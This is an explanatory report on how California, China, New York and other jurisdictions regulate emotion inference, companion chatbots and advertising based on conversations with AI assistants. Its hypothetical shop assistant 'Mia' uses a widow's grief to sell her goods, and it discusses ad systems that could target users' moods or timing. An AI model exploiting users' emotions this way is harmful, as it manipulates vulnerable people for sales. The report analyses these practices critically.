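The California Consumer Privacy Act, passed in 2018 and strengthened by voters in 2020, gives people rights over the data held about them by certain companies, including those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million. Unlike the GDPR, it does not require a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. A company may generally collect and use the data if it gives notice and keeps to purposes that are reasonably necessary and proportionate.

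The Act's definition of personal information includes inferences that a company draws to create a profile of a consumer's "psychological trends", "behavior" and "attitudes". An "angry" label in the woman's customer file fits that description well. In March 2022 Attorney General Rob Bonta confirmed in a formal opinion that people who ask to see their data are also entitled to inferences the company generated internally. The company can keep its algorithm secret, but it must disclose the inference unless it can show that an exception applies.

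She can therefore ask the retailer for the label, and for a correction if the software misread her. Her right to deletion is weaker, because it covers information that the retailer collected *from* her, and the retailer can argue that it created the label itself. If the system showed the label on the employee's screen but never stored it, she will probably find nothing.

The Act gives stronger protection to sensitive personal information. People can tell a company to limit its use of such information to certain purposes, such as providing the service they asked for. The list includes health data, precise location and, since 2025, neural data, which companies obtain by measuring activity in the nervous system. It does not include emotions. Three items on the list come close:

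- Biometric information counts as sensitive when a company processes it to identify someone, but the retailer's software only estimates mood.
- Neural data excludes anything that a company infers from non-neural information, such as a voice.
- Information about health could include a label such as "depressed", but hardly "angry".

The right to limit is therefore unlikely to help the woman in Fresno, but she can still opt out of the sale of her data. The Act defines a sale broadly, so the retailer may be selling her data if it gives the vendor her call in return for something of value and the vendor may use the call freely for its own business. A contract that limits the vendor to using the call on the retailer's behalf avoids a sale and also gives the vendor a better argument in a wiretapping case.

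People cannot sue over these rights, because the Act allows private suits only for certain data breaches. They can complain to the Attorney General or the California Privacy Protection Agency, which can seek up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional. The Act also exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers, so bank customers have even less recourse.

### What the rules on automated decisions left out

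The privacy agency came close to regulating emotion inference directly. Its draft rules of November 2024 covered "physical or biological identification or profiling", which included analysing a person's vocal intonation, facial expressions and gestures to infer emotion. A company that used this technology for an important decision, or for what the draft called extensive profiling, would have had to check that it worked as intended and did not discriminate. Extensive profiling included behavioural advertising, even when a company used only customers' activity on its own services. People could also have opted out of having their data used to train such systems.

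The agency cut back the draft in 2025 after businesses, some legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom objected that it went too far. The final rules took effect on 1 January 2026. They give people notice, an explanation and, with exceptions, an opt-out when a company uses automated technology to make a "significant decision" about them. Companies that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

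Two definitions keep most customer service out of these rules. A significant decision is one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or health care, and the rules exclude advertising. The technology must also replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The draft had included tools that only helped a person decide. The furniture retailer could use the label to send the woman to a different queue, or to decide whether to offer her a refund, without letting her opt out.

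The final rules mention emotion recognition in the part on risk assessments. A company must assess the risks to people's privacy before it processes personal information that it intends to use, or let others use, to train emotion-recognition technology. So if the retailer lets its vendor train emotion software on the woman's call, the retailer has to weigh the benefits against the risks. If it only uses software that the vendor has already trained, this provision does not apply.

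The agency may have reasoned that training involves far more people and spreads any error to every later client. But the label affects the caller whether or not her voice helped train the software. The assessment also does little for her, because the company has to give it to regulators on request but not to her. The draft's requirement to test whether the technology worked would have helped her more, because such systems perform poorly on natural speech.

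### The 2019 law on hidden bots

If the retailer replaced its employee with a chatbot, another California law could apply. Since July 2019, the state has prohibited passing off a bot as human online in order to deceive someone about the content of the conversation and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. A company that clearly and conspicuously discloses that it is using a bot is not liable under this law.

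The law is much narrower than the EU's duty to reveal a chatbot, because it requires an intention to mislead and, for companies, concerns only sales. A bot called "Emma" that pretends to be a sympathetic employee while it sells a sofa could break the law, but it would probably be lawful if it only handled complaints. The law's definition of "online" covers websites and apps, so it does not seem to include a voice agent on an ordinary phone call.

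The law also doesn't address emotion. Once Emma discloses that it is a bot, it can estimate the customer's mood and time its offers accordingly. Maine has a similar disclosure law for chatbots that might mislead consumers, but it doesn't require intent, as California's does. Utah generally requires companies to disclose their use of AI when a customer clearly asks. California's more recent law on companion chatbots is stricter but exempts customer service.

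### Emotion inference on workers

From January 2027, AB 1883 will give the employee who takes the woman's call protection that the woman lacks. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 with three other laws on AI at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

The final text of *AB 1883* (CalMatters, 2026) prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect neural data. A surveillance tool is any system that collects employees' data, communications, biometrics or behaviour by means other than a person's direct observation. The inference need not come from a voice or face, so the law also appears to cover software that looks for frustration in an employee's emails.

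Employers can still monitor staff in other ways, such as measuring how long an employee talks, but they cannot score how irritated she sounds. One clause permits surveillance tools "to ensure safety", which an employer might read as allowing emotion inference on tired or distressed drivers. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees*, takes the stricter view that a safety tool is allowed only if it does not fall under the ban. An analysis of an earlier version of the bill, written for the California State Assembly, stated this condition expressly. The law also exempts certain aviation, defence and space work where federal rules or contracts make a surveillance tool reasonably necessary.

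The legislature narrowed the bill considerably before passing it. The version a committee analysed in the spring also restricted facial recognition and let workers sue, according to the California Legislature. The Senate Appropriations Committee removed the right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

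Barnes & Thornburg note that the total penalty depends on whether the authorities count violations by employee, by use or by incident. For a call centre with 200 employees who each take 40 calls a day, the maximum would be $100,000 if they counted by employee and $4 million for a single day if they counted by call.

The law doesn't cover customers because it applies only to tools that an employer uses "on employees". The California Labor Federation sponsored the bill, now part of the Labor Code, to limit what employers can do to people who depend on them for a living. The EU makes the same distinction, and the imbalance of power at work is a good reason for it. But the Assembly's analysis also called such practices "scientifically questionable", and the software is no more reliable when it analyzes customers.

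The ban's wording may accidentally give callers some protection, because it refers to an *individual's* emotional state, not an employee's. If the retailer uses call software to rate its staff by how angry their customers sound, it is arguably using a surveillance tool on employees to infer an individual's emotions. A court would probably look at the law's purpose and interpret "individual" as the worker. Still, a cautious company might stop using customers' moods in staff appraisals. Budapest Bank used them this way, and the EU ban does not seem to cover the practice.

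### Does "this call may be recorded" cover emotion analysis?

The message on the woman's call is good evidence that she agreed to a recording. Several of the suits are about whether such a message also covers an outside company's AI. Galanter, a caller who sued the AI company Cresta, admits hearing that the call might be "monitored or recorded for quality purposes" (Fisher Phillips, *AI Call Monitoring Lawsuits Are Heating Up*), but alleges that nobody disclosed the third-party AI or its use of the call for other purposes. The plaintiff in *Thompson* makes a similar argument about a notice that her call "will be recorded".

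The courts have not given a final answer, but the standard in *Turner* favours callers. To find consent at an early stage, a judge must conclude that the disclosure explicitly notifies people of the practice and has only one plausible interpretation. Chase's account agreement stated that the bank might record calls and use customers' voices to verify their identity, but that did not settle whether they had agreed to Nuance's involvement. The message about the sofa call discloses much less. Farley and Saladrigas warn companies that the standard sentence may not be enough when a third party analyses the call as it happens.

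Telling a customer that her call is recorded for "quality purposes" should not count as getting her consent to emotion analysis. She learns that the company will keep what she said, but not that it will draw conclusions from how she said it. Companies can argue that "quality purposes" includes checking whether customers are satisfied, and that most people now expect software to do some of this work. That argument is reasonable for a review of how the employee behaved, but weaker for a label that goes into the customer's file and affects how the company treats her next time.

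But California law requires her consent only in some circumstances. If an outside vendor listens in and could use the call for its own purposes, she may be able to recover $5,000 because she did not consent. If the retailer runs the same software itself, or a court finds that the vendor is only the retailer's tool, the sentence covers the recording and the analysis needs no separate consent.

Her practical choices are therefore limited. She can hang up and write instead, although the retailer may analyse her words there too. She can ask the employee to turn off the software, but the retailer does not have to agree. Afterwards she can ask to see the label, dispute it and opt out of any sale of her data, but she cannot stop the retailer from estimating her mood the next time she calls.

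## Companion-chatbot laws that exempt customer service

China and at least eleven US states now have laws on chatbots that act as friends, partners or confidants. These laws address emulated empathy more directly than the EU and California rules described so far, and China's also limits what a company may do with what people confide. But most exempt customer service, so they rarely protect someone dealing with a bank or a shop.

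Lawmakers were thinking of companion chatbots, which companies offer for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming deeply attached to a character on Character.ai. His mother alleged in a lawsuit, since settled, that the character had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Chinese policy experts often cite the case.

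### China's Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, the measures apply to AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public ongoing emotional interaction, including care, companionship and support, through text, image, sound or video.

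Five of the duties would matter to customers if they applied to service bots:

- Disclosure: the provider must make users aware that they are dealing with AI and not a person.
- Dependence: the provider must not indulge users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. If a user shows signs of dependence, it must display a prominent reminder that AI produces the replies. It must also remind users of the time after every two hours of unbroken use.
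- Manipulation: the provider must not use psychological manipulation or similar methods to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests.
- Exit: users must be able to leave easily, for example by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword. The provider must then stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going to hold them back.
- Conversation data: the provider generally needs a user's clear consent to pass conversations to a third party, and must let users copy and delete them. It needs separate consent, given for that specific use, to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations.

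The ban on manipulation matters most for selling. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, an analysis for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, interpret it as covering improper steering of purchases and investments. The ban seems easier to breach than the EU's ban on manipulative AI, because the harm does not have to be significant.

The fines are low. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that commits a serious breach or refuses to correct one faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the breach harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also order the provider to stop the service, which would hurt a large company far more than a fine.

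The Measures also push providers to infer users' emotions. When a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user threatens suicide or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A provider can hardly do this without estimating how users feel. It must protect their privacy as it does so, but the Measures do not give users a right to refuse the estimate.

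### How customer service dropped out of the Chinese rules

The first version would have covered many more chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), published for comment on 27 December 2025, applied to any AI product that imitated human personality, thinking and communication and interacted emotionally with people. It did not require the interaction to be ongoing, and it did not exclude customer service. Singer and Sheehan pointed out that this description could fit nearly every public chatbot. A shop's chatbot that wrote "I understand how upsetting this must be" might have been covered.

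The draft's duties were also heavier. According to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, it would have required providers to remind users at each login that they were talking to AI, have a human employee take over if a user spoke of suicide, and get separate consent before training on any conversation. Chinese companies normally train on users' chats by default and let them opt out, so Singer and Sheehan expected the regulator to soften the consent rule.

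The final text requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information, so a provider needs it to train on a chat about a user's illness but not on one about a late parcel. It no longer includes the login reminder or the human takeover. Article 2 now covers only ongoing emotional interaction, and a new paragraph excludes intelligent customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research that do not involve such interaction.

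The new paragraph may exclude customer service as a category, on the assumption that such bots never form emotional relationships, or it may exclude a service bot only as long as it does not form one. City-Yuwa's translation supports the second, conditional reading. So do 段 and colleagues, who treat "ongoing" as the dividing line, with one-off service chats outside the rules and long-term emotional companionship inside. Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, even lists customer service among the uses of human-like AI. The summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) is closer to the category reading, since it gives customer service as an example of a service without ongoing emotional interaction. The conditional reading is better, because the phrase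 about ongoing interaction would otherwise add little.

The Measures do not define how long or how personal an exchange must be to count as ongoing. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the unclear concepts and recommends a general definition with a list of examples. It also recommends separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would help a shop that rents its chatbot from an AI company work out which of the two is responsible.

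### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and most of its duties have applied since 1 January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Such a system has human-like features and can sustain a relationship over several interactions.

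ZwillGen's lawyers point out that the law covers chatbots based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended, and so probably includes most general-purpose language models. The exclusion for business bots therefore narrows the law considerably, removing any bot "used only for customer service, a business' operational purposes" or a few similar tasks, such as technical help and in-house research.

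An earlier version of the bill excluded only bots used for customer service, according to analyses by the California Senate Judiciary Committee and the California State Assembly. The phrase "operational purposes" could be the most important addition, because a company might describe almost anything its bot does, including selling, as part of its operations.

The law gives adults fairly little protection. The operator must tell them that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also have a published protocol for dealing with suicidal users. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell them that the chatbot is AI and remind them to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

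California has since added protections for children. Under SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The bills Newsom signed that day also limit the length of chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

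### New York's three-part test

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, and the Attorney General enforces it, according to Mondaq's *State Companion Bot Laws*. Its definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), is more specific than California's. An AI companion must be designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship, and it must do so by all three of the following means:

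- It keeps information from earlier sessions, along with the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and encourage more of it.
- It asks emotion-based questions that the user did not prompt.
- It carries on an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The law excludes any system that a business uses "solely for customer service or to strictly provide users with information" about its own products and services, the customer's account or other matters strictly related to its customer service. Unlike California's exclusion, this one does not extend to a business's operations in general, but it expressly mentions product information, so it covers ordinary sales bots.

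New York's law also defines "emotional recognition algorithms" to include software that detects emotion in text. The notice duty in the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such software. But New York's definition only describes one technology that an AI companion may use, so it creates no new duties for a shop that labels typed complaints "angry".

Section 1702, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702*, requires the operator to clearly notify users, including adults, that they are not communicating with a human, even if they obviously know. The operator must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, on Public.law, also requires the operator to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal users and refer them to a crisis service.

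| | China | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that it is AI | Always | Adults only if they could be misled, known minors always | At the start, up to once a day |
| Reminders during long use | Every two hours | Every three hours for known minors | Every three hours for everyone |
| Ban on manipulating adults | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to let users leave without obstruction | Yes | No | No |
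| Consent rules for conversation data | Yes | No | No |
| Enforcement | Government authorities | Lawsuits by injured people | Attorney General |

From 1 January 2027, a second New York law will prohibit twelve kinds of "unsafe" companion features for users under 18. Penalties may include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) lists simulated emotions, flattery and the use of something a child confided the day before among the restricted features. The law thus restricts much of what makes emulated empathy commercially useful, but only for children.

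### The states that followed in 2026

State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts eleven states with chatbot laws by June: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

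Oregon and Washington passed their laws in March, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's definition of a companion chatbot resembles California's, while Oregon's covers systems that simulate a sustained platonic, intimate or romantic relationship. Both laws exclude software used solely for customer service, technical support or business operations, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* warns that neither law clearly distinguishes a companion from a service bot that remembers users and personalises its replies.

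Washington's law addresses selling only when the user is a minor. It bars a companion chatbot from asking minors for gifts or in-app purchases that it presents as necessary to keep the relationship going, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

A few states regulate commercial bots more generally. California, Maine and Utah have disclosure laws that do not target companion bots, and the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) lists another in New Jersey. Utah separately limits advertising in mental-health chatbots. According to LegiPlex, New York bill S8874 would make businesses disclose and describe in plain English any AI that influences customers through automated support or targeted advertising. The bill, which is still a proposal, would apply whether or not the bot is a companion.

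### Federal attempts to override state laws

Companies that operate nationwide would prefer one federal rule to eleven or more state ones. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a federal law that would override them but leave state child-safety rules alone.

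An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress would have to override the law, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Levy reported in late October 2026 that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI, and no federal law has displaced the companion laws. If Congress passed an override modeled on the order, the rules for minors would probably survive, while New York's reminders for adults would be more at risk.

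### A shop assistant that consoles a widow

Suppose a woman's husband has died, and she writes to an online shop to cancel his order for walking boots. The shop's assistant, "Mia", tells her that it is AI, cancels the order, offers condolences and saves the death in her customer file. Over the next five weeks, Mia opens chats by asking how she is sleeping, mentions that she finds Sundays hardest and tells her she can always talk to it. It also recommends a weighted blanket, a photo album and scented candles, and she buys all three.

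In China, the Measures would probably apply. Mia imitates a caring person and offers emotional support for weeks, so on the conditional reading the shop loses the customer-service exclusion. The shop would have to let the customer delete the chats, and it could not give her story to a funeral-insurance company without her clear consent. Mia would not have been allowed to send another consoling message to keep her there when she tried to leave. It is harder to say whether the sales were manipulation. Buying a blanket at the normal price is not unreasonable, but the case would be stronger if Mia had told the customer that buying it would ease her grief.

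Mia has the capabilities that California's SB 243 describes. The shop would argue that it is exempt because it uses Mia only for customer service and its own operations, and that kindness to a bereaved customer is good service. The woman could answer that asking about her sleep for five weeks is neither customer service nor operations. The word "only" supports her argument and "operational purposes" supports the shop's, so a court could decide either way. Even if she won, SB 243 would do little for her, because she already knew that Mia was AI and the law does not restrict selling to adults.

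In New York, the result depends on Mia's unprompted questions. Mia already remembers the woman and talks with her about personal matters, so asking unprompted how she sleeps completes the three-part test. The shop could still argue that it designed Mia to sell, not to simulate a friendship. But its argument for exclusion is weaker than in California because Mia neither "solely" serves customers nor "strictly" provides product information. If the shop reprogrammed Mia to offer sympathy only when the woman raised the subject, Mia would no longer be an AI companion under New York law, though the sympathy would probably affect the woman's purchases in much the same way.

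| Law | Does Mia fit the definition? | Does the customer-service exclusion apply? | What would the woman gain if the law applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Yes | Probably not, because the emotional interaction is ongoing | Easy exit, control over her data and a ban on manipulation |
| California's SB 243 | Yes | Uncertain | A suicide-prevention protocol |
| New York's companion law | Probably, because of the unprompted questions | Probably not | Repeated AI notices and a suicide-prevention protocol |
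| Oregon and Washington laws | Probably | Uncertain | AI notices and a suicide-prevention protocol |

General consumer law may help her more than the American companion laws, because it does not depend on what kind of bot she was talking to. Eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. A state could bring a similar case against a shop over its treatment of grieving customers, but it would have to prove deception or unfairness, and Mia never lied about being AI.

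### Why lawmakers exempt customer service

The best argument for the exemption is that companion rules make little sense for ordinary service. China's Measures require providers to collect users' ages and a guardian's or emergency contact's details, so without the exemption a customer might have to name an emergency contact before asking about a parcel. A provider with 100,000 monthly users must submit a safety assessment, a threshold any large bank's chatbot would pass. Break reminders every two or three hours would almost never appear in a service chat that lasts a few minutes.

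Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* argued that SB 243's definition might still cover website assistants with harmless purposes, despite its exclusion for customer service. Companies that had done nothing to encourage attachment would then bear compliance costs, and some might make their bots colder to stay outside the law, which would not help customers with ordinary complaints.

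Customer service bots also pose a lower risk of attachment. In *California Companion Chatbot Bill*, Bass, Berry & Sims describes the exemption as covering transactional bots used for a single interaction. Someone who contacts an airline twice a year is unlikely to become attached to its chatbot. 段 and colleagues add that excluding customer service lets Chinese regulators concentrate on the services where emotional manipulation is most likely.

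But attachment is only one of the dangers. Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an interview with Xin Yanyan of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, describes how people disclose more and more to a chatbot they trust, which lets it identify their weak points and the company use the information commercially. A companion app has to turn that trust into subscriptions or longer use, but a shop can use it to make a sale in the same conversation, so a much weaker attachment is enough to cause harm.

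### Stated purpose or actual behaviour

Critics object that the exemption depends on what a company says its bot is for, not on what the bot does. The wording of the American laws is somewhat better than that, because "used only for" and "used solely for" refer to actual use, which a court could determine by reading Mia's chats. In practice, the company decides for itself whether it is exempt. Hardly anyone outside the company sees the conversations, and a customer who believes she is talking to a shop has no reason to look up companion-chatbot laws.

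A rule based only on behaviour would also cause problems, because companies need to know before they launch a bot whether they must comply, and a language model's behaviour depends partly on the customer. A lonely man who chatted to a parcel company's bot every evening could turn it into a companion without the company intending it.

Singer and Sheehan describe a middle way proposed by Hong Yanqing, a Chinese legal scholar who helps draft technical standards. An exchange would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the AI's emotion recognition is switched on, the result affects its replies, and it responds in a structured empathetic style. A polite parcel bot without emotion recognition would meet at most one. A bank's bot that detects anger and softens its tone would meet two, even in a single call, so the test could cover customer service that the final Measures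 leave out. It would be harder to apply to a language model that adapts to mood without producing an emotion label.

New York could take the simpler route of removing its exclusion. This would put little burden on ordinary businesses, because the three criteria in its definition are features that a company chooses to build. Most service bots do not ask customers unprompted questions about their feelings, so they would fall outside the law anyway. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* likewise says that the excluded tools clearly do not meet the definition. The exclusion therefore matters mainly for bots like Mia that do behave like companions. California could not remove its exclusion without rewriting its definition, since almost any service bot built on a modern language model can keep a lonely customer company.

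## Advertising based on conversations with AI assistants

Mia, the online shop's assistant in the last example, used what a widow confided to sell the shop's own goods. A company that runs a general AI assistant can also use what people tell the assistant to advertise other companies' goods. Since December 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Neither company describes its system as choosing ads by mood, but people tell these assistants about breakups, debts and sleepless nights. Ads based on those conversations can reflect people's feelings even if the system never labels those feelings.

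### Meta's apps

Meta (2025) announced in October 2025 that it would use text and voice conversations with its AI to personalise posts and ads. Someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups or ads for boots. According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, the revised policy covers a person's prompts, the AI's responses, the actions requested and any feedback. It also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about that person, so a man who asks the assistant how to comfort his divorced sister gives Meta information about her.

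Meta does not base ads on conversations about health, politics, religion, philosophical beliefs, race or ethnicity, sexual orientation or trade union membership. The list closely follows the GDPR's specially protected categories and, like them, leaves out emotion. Depression falls under health, but a breakup, loneliness or worry about money does not.

Meta notified people in its apps and by email from 7 October 2025, ten weeks before the change took effect on 16 December. It pointed them to Ads Preferences and other controls for adjusting what they see, but the announcement describes no setting that stops the use of AI conversations altogether. WhatsApp users can also prevent their AI conversations there from affecting ads on their other Meta accounts by not linking WhatsApp to those accounts.

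Meta introduced the change in "most regions". It excluded the UK, the EU and South Korea, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who ask AI about sexual and reproductive health.

### Ads in ChatGPT

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that advertising combined with AI was "uniquely unsettling". On 9 February 2026 the company began testing ads in ChatGPT on logged-in American adults with the Free plan or the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ads were matched to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. OpenAI labels the ads as sponsored, separates them from ChatGPT's answers and gives advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks.

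According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, users can turn off personalisation, keep past chats and memory out of ad selection, delete their ad data, hide an ad or ask why they are seeing it. None of these settings stops ads based on the current conversation. To avoid those ads, users have to pay for a more expensive plan, accept a free version with fewer messages and tools, or use a temporary chat.

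OpenAI loosened its rules on where ads may appear during the year. At launch, it kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies*. By the summer it was accepting ads for credit cards, personal loans and health insurance from some approved American advertisers. A person who asks how to combine several card debts may now see an ad, unless the conversation reveals serious hardship.

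In November OpenAI gave more detail on which conversations it keeps free of ads. These are conversations where a user shows unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, where someone has a sensitive health condition or significant mental distress, or where a real person is emotionally vulnerable, for example because of grief, loneliness, relationship distress or serious financial hardship. A passing mention of such a problem does not necessarily keep ads out.

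Meanwhile, the business grew quickly. By October, OpenAI was offering ads in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Advertisers can also target lists of their own customers and ask the system to aim for purchases instead of clicks, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to keep its assistant Claude free of ads.

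### Topic, mood and timing

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to plan a week of dinners and adds that she is worn out and has not had a weekend to herself in months.

If an AI assistant shows a user an ad for a meal kit because she asked about dinners, it has chosen the ad by topic. If it concludes that she is exhausted and offers her a weekend at a spa hotel, it has chosen by mood. It could also choose by timing, for example by holding back the meal kit ad until she writes that she cannot face another evening of cooking. The product would be unrelated to her feelings, but she would see the ad when she was least inclined to compare prices.

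These methods are easier to separate in theory than in software. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model in ChatGPT interprets what the user wants over several turns and then runs an auction. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the auction as relevance-weighted and second-price. In the usual form of this auction, each ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the ad's estimated relevance. The ad with the highest score wins, and its advertiser pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

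Suppose, with invented figures, that the meal-kit company bids $2 for a click and its ad has a relevance of 0.9, while the spa hotel bids $6 with a relevance of 0.2. The meal kit's score, bid times relevance, is 1.8 and the hotel's is 1.2, so the meal-kit company wins and pays 1.2 / 0.9, or $1.33. If the woman's remark about being worn out doubles the hotel's relevance to 0.4, its score rises to 2.4, and the hotel wins and pays 1.8 / 0.4, or $4.50. Her exhaustion then determines which ad she sees and more than triples the price of her click, even though the system never labels her as exhausted.

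Emotions can similarly affect when ads appear. OpenAI selects ads partly by "expected outcomes", and a system that aims for purchases will favour the conditions that tend to precede them. If people buy more at midnight after a long and unhappy conversation, the system could learn to advertise then, even if nobody intended it. OpenAI's placement rules should prevent this in the worst cases, but they do not cover ordinary stress or disappointment.

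Some researchers treat the timing of ads as a separate problem. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes an advertising system with an "Opportunity Gate", a model that decides whether a conversation should get an ad. The team collected 30,000 human-labelled conversations and used 27,000 of them for training. The test was whether an ad would help with the user's current goal without harming the conversation. That standard is considerate of users, but a company could train the same kind of gate to look for moments when they are vulnerable.

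Advertisers can also supply information about emotion themselves. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number*, Cox (2026) reports buying two test ads for the news site 404 Media. OpenAI let him describe, in ordinary words, the conversations where the ads would be relevant. OpenAI's ad policies do not address whether an advertiser may write "people who feel stressed". Advertisers can also upload email addresses and phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to its users. The furniture retailer from the California example could upload the numbers of every customer its call software had marked as anxious. The list would need to include at least 25,000 people, and OpenAI could not tell what they had in common.

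### What the policies rule out and leave open

| How the company chooses the ad | Meta's announcement | OpenAI's policies |
|---|---|---|
| By topic | Allowed, apart from seven topics | Allowed, apart from sensitive or unsuitable conversations |
| By inferred mood | Not mentioned, though the health exclusion should cover mental illness | Not mentioned, though a conversation that shows serious vulnerability gets no ads |
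| By timing | Not mentioned | Ruled out during a conversation that shows grief, loneliness or similar distress, but not afterwards |

Meta limits which information it uses for ads, while OpenAI limits where ads appear, so each allows some ads that the other's approach would prevent. If the widow told ChatGPT about her husband's death on Sunday, she should see no ad in that conversation. If she asked for short trip ideas on Monday with personalisation and memory switched on, ChatGPT may use her past chats to select an ad, and neither the ad policies nor the help page excludes Sunday's chat. If she told Meta's AI instead, her husband's death would fall outside the seven topics, so Meta could use it straight away.

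OpenAI's protection also depends on emotion inference, because its software has to recognise loneliness and grief in typed words to keep ads out of those conversations. This is a good use of the technology, since a false alarm only means the user misses an ad. But the policies do not state whether OpenAI keeps the result or whether the systems that choose ads can use it. The software will also miss some users who are lonely or grieving. In the Dutch service chats that Labat and colleagues studied, the trained models failed to detect any fear. Newer models probably do better, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much better.

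Outsiders can check some of what users see. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports a test in which SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, entered 50,006 commercial prompts in the US. Ads appeared on one in four prompts, and one in seven ads was for the wrong topic. Researchers could use the same method to study sensitive conversations by entering several thousand messages about grief, debt and loneliness, some plain and some indirect, and counting the ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the ads.

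Researchers can also record the data that leaves a user's browser. Wang (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed "pregnancy test near me" into chatbots and recorded the network traffic. Fifteen of the chatbots shared the conversation's web address or an identifier for the chat with outside advertising, analytics or social media services. This method can't show what a company does on its own servers, where it would infer a user's mood or choose when to show an ad.

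### Complaints and replies

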